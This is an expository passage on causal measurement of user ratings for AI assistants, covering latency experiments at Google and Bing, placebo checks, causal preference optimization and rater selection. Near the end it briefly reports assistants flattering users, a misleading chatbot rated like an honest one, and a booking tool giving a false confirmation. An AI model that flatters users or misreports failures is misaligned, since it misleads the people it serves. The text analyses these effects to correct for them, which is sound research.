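In Copilot Arena, waits varied because some models were slower than others. A cleaner way to measure the effect of waiting is to slow the product for randomly chosen users and change nothing else. *Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reported several such experiments, in which Google's servers paused for a fraction of a second while producing a page of results.

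| Added delay | Point at which the server paused | Duration | Change in daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 milliseconds | Before sending anything | 4 weeks | None |
| 100 milliseconds | Before sending anything | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 milliseconds | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 200 milliseconds | After the advertisements | 4 weeks | −0.30% |
| 400 milliseconds | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |

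The search results were the same in both groups, so the delay must have caused the fall in searches. In laboratory tests, people generally can't detect an added delay of less than half a second on a search page. If the same was true of Google's users, asking them why they searched less would not have revealed the cause.

The effect also grew with exposure, so a one-week test would have underestimated it. Among users who were in the experiment from the start, the 400-millisecond delay reduced searches by 0.44 per cent in the first three weeks and 0.74 per cent in the next three. In the five weeks after Google removed the delay, these users still made 0.21 per cent fewer searches than the control group.

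Bing found effects in the same direction. Kohavi and colleagues describe a two-week test that delayed pages by 100 milliseconds for one tenth of users and by 250 milliseconds for another tenth. The longer delay lowered revenue by about 1.5 per cent and the click rate by 0.25 per cent. In a later test with almost 20 million users, Bing delayed only the right-hand panel of the page by 250 milliseconds and detected no effect on its main measures. A delay seems to matter most when it holds up the part of the page that people are waiting for.

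Engineers can use such a test to separate a new feature's benefit from the harm from its slowness. Suppose a feature raises clicks by 1 per cent even though it slows the page by 250 milliseconds. If that delay alone lowers clicks by 0.25 per cent, the feature should raise them by about 1.25 per cent without the delay, assuming the two effects add up.

These experiments measured use rather than satisfaction. Brutlag argues that more searches indicate more satisfied users if everything else stays the same, which is reasonable here because the results did not change. The argument would be weaker if the results had changed, since people also search again when they haven't found what they wanted.

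### Measuring what a wait does to thumbs

An assistant's operator could run the same experiment on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The software would delay the start of randomly chosen answers by, say, five seconds, without changing the text. The table uses invented figures to show what the log might contain after a million delayed answers and a million undelayed ones.

| | No added delay | 5 seconds added |
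|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | 4,200 | 4,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 70.0% | 65.6% |

In this example, each second of waiting lowers ratings by about 0.9 percentage points. The operator could use that measured figure, instead of the one point per second assumed in the previous section, to correct an older log.

The counts per million answers are more informative than the share of thumbs-up. Chance determined which answers were slow, so the delay caused both the 200 fewer thumbs-up and the 300 more thumbs-down. Those effects could come from a change in what users thought or in how readily they clicked. The distinction matters for learning whether people liked slow answers less, but not for correcting a log of thumbs.

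Three choices in the design affect how useful the figure is:

- *Several lengths of delay.* Bing found that the effect of a delay grew roughly in proportion to its length. That may not hold for assistants, since people in the laboratory rated written answers as more thoughtful after a longer wait.
- *Separate coin flips for delay and version.* The operator can then check whether a delay costs both versions the same number of points. If it costs one of them more, a single correction for both would be wrong.
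- *Assignment by user as well as by answer.* Delaying single answers shows the immediate effect. A group of users who always wait longer shows whether the effect grows, as it did at Google.

The experiment would need a lot of traffic because so few answers get rated. It would also make the product slightly worse for users in the slowed group, which is a reason to keep that group small.

Operators can randomise some influences on ratings, though not users' moods. They could hide the version's name from a random half of its users to measure how expectations affect ratings. In the booking case, they could show some travellers, chosen at random, the tool's error message to measure how much travellers' ratings of a false confirmation depend on not seeing the failure.

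### Effects that ought to be zero

A *placebo check* looks for an effect on ratings from something that cannot affect them. If an effect appears, it comes from chance, a confounder or a measurement fault. The simplest version gives both groups in an A/B test the same assistant. At the usual threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty of these tests should show a significant difference by chance. If many more do, there is a fault in the assignment, the logging or the statistics.

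Copilot Arena in effect contains a placebo check, although Chi and colleagues did not present it as one. Their style adjustment included the difference in speed between the two models. Users saw both completions at the same time and couldn't know which had taken longer, so speed could not have directly affected their choice. Yet the estimated coefficient was −0.17 (confidence interval −0.33 to 0.00), meaning that users tended to choose the faster model's completion.

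This may be chance, since the interval just reaches zero. But speed may also be correlated with something users could see in the code. Many of the models had to repeat part of the surrounding code, which the software then removed. A model that repeated too much would have taken longer and might also have left a messier completion. If something like this happened, it would be a mistake to interpret the coefficient as users' dislike of waiting.

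Analysts can run similar checks on logs without random assignment. Tomorrow's server load can't affect today's ratings, so if the two are still correlated after the analyst adjusts for today's load, the adjustment has probably missed something that lasts for days, such as a holiday. Passing the check is weaker evidence, because it can't detect a confounder that affects today's load but not tomorrow's.

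Measurement errors can also distort randomised tests. Bing once added code to its results page that should have slowed it and slightly reduced clicks, but recorded clicks rose. Kohavi and colleagues explain that some browsers dropped the message reporting a click when the user left the page. The new code gave the message more time to get through, so Bing recorded a larger share of clicks even though people weren't clicking more. A test of an assistant could have the same problem if the thumbs buttons appear only once an answer is complete. A faster version would then collect more ratings because more users would still be there to see the buttons.

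Surprisingly good results deserve the most suspicion. Kohavi and colleagues calculate the probability that a statistically significant improvement is real, for tests with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true one. The probability is 89 per cent if a third of the changes a company tries are real improvements, but only 3.1 per cent if one in 500 is, as for the breakthroughs they describe at Bing.

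### Training on randomly assigned texts

The experiments so far compare finished products. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, use random assignment to train a language model. Their method, *causal preference optimization*, starts from data in which people read randomly assigned texts and each gave a numerical response. It then estimates how people would respond, on average, to texts from a new model:

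estimated value = average of (P_new / P_assigned) × response

Each rating is weighted by the probability that the new model writes the text, divided by the probability that the experiment assigned it. Suppose an experiment shows each of two texts to half of the readers, and 60 per cent like the first and 30 per cent like the second. If the new model writes the first text 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent, the weights are 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 and 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The estimated share of readers who would like the new model's text is half of 1.6 × 60 plus half of 0.4 × 30, or 54 per cent. Training adjusts the model to raise this estimate.

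A doubly robust version adds a model that predicts people's responses and uses the weights to correct its errors, as in the previous section. The estimate is still correct on average even if the predictions are exactly reversed. If the prediction model predicts 30 per cent for the first text and 60 for the second, the average prediction for the new model's texts is 36 per cent. The weighted errors add 18 points, so the total is again 54. This works because the experimenter knows the assignment probabilities, which someone correcting an ordinary log has to estimate.

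Lin and colleagues tested both versions with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In one dataset, annotators judged whether online comments were hateful. The other came from an experiment in which people read short arguments about the Hong Kong protests, assembled at random from prepared passages, and rated from 0 to 100 how far the United States should support Hong Kong. GPT-4 then compared texts from the trained models. The doubly robust version significantly outperformed training on predicted responses alone on the hate speech data, and the simpler weighted version did so on the Hong Kong data.

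The researchers imitated severe confounding by reversing the sign of every Hong Kong response used to train the prediction model. Training on predictions alone then produced significantly worse texts. The doubly robust version improved, and the researchers do not explain why. Reversing every response is a crude substitute for real confounding, which usually distorts some responses more than others.

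The experiments also cannot fully confirm the proof's result. The proof assumes that the assignment probabilities are known, but the researchers estimated P_assigned with another language model because they found that this worked better. It is also uncertain how well GPT-4 judges these texts. Its agreement with human annotators on the Hong Kong texts was low (kappa = 0.22), though no lower than the humans' agreement with one another (0.17).

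No live assistant was involved, but an assistant's own log has some of the same properties. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so for a given prompt and model version, the answer a user gets depends on random numbers that the user's mood doesn't affect. A company that stores each answer's probability therefore knows P_assigned without running a separate experiment. For long answers, though, the weights still vary enormously, as they do for any log from an older model.

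### Who rates, when, and for what

Random assignment makes the groups of users comparable, but not the groups of raters, because a response can affect who rates it. If 0.6 per cent of answers get a rating and 70 per cent of those ratings are thumbs-up, the share of all answers that users liked could be anywhere from 0.4 to 99.8 per cent, depending on what users thought of the unrated answers. Asking a random sample of users for their opinion narrows the range. If 60 per cent of them reply and 70 per cent of the replies are favourable, the true share lies between 42 and 82 per cent. That range is still too wide to distinguish two similar versions without further assumptions, so the proportion of people who reply matters more than the number asked.

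The length of a test also matters, because users' surprise at a change can fade. When Microsoft's MSN site began opening a link to its email service in a new tab, 20 per cent of the first day's feedback messages were about the change, and most of those were complaints. Kohavi and colleagues report that the figure fell to 4 per cent in the second week and 2 per cent in the third and fourth, while the increase in clicks that had justified the change lasted. A model trained on the first day's messages would have learned mostly from users' surprise. Kohavi and colleagues consider such novelty effects uncommon, but recommend running tests for two weeks to look for them.

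Two weeks may be too short for an assistant that gives advice on careers or relationships. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people rated an honest and a misleading chatbot almost equally until they learned what they had bought. An operator can keep a randomly chosen group on the old version for months and then ask both groups again, but it cannot train on those answers until then.

A longer test still measures the total effect of a response, including the effect of flattery, which may be why OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o looked favourable. An operator could measure the effect of opening compliments by removing them from a random half of the answers that have them and comparing the ratings. If a compliment raises ratings by eight points, the developer can subtract eight points from the reward of every answer that contains one. Somebody still has to decide that compliments should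 not be rewarded, because the experiment only measures their effect. Subtler forms of flattery, such as agreeing with a user's bad plan, are harder to remove without changing the rest of the answer.

The more honest version of a product can also do worse in a valid test. Microsoft tested a new page for its Office software and counted clicks on the links that led to a purchase, because purchases were difficult to count. Clicks per user fell by 64 per cent. The new page showed the price, so fewer people clicked, but those who did were much more likely to buy. An assistant that tells users early what it can't do may likewise get fewer thumbs-up but leave fewer people with a failed task. The operator will see the second effect only if they choose a measure of completed tasks before the test begins.
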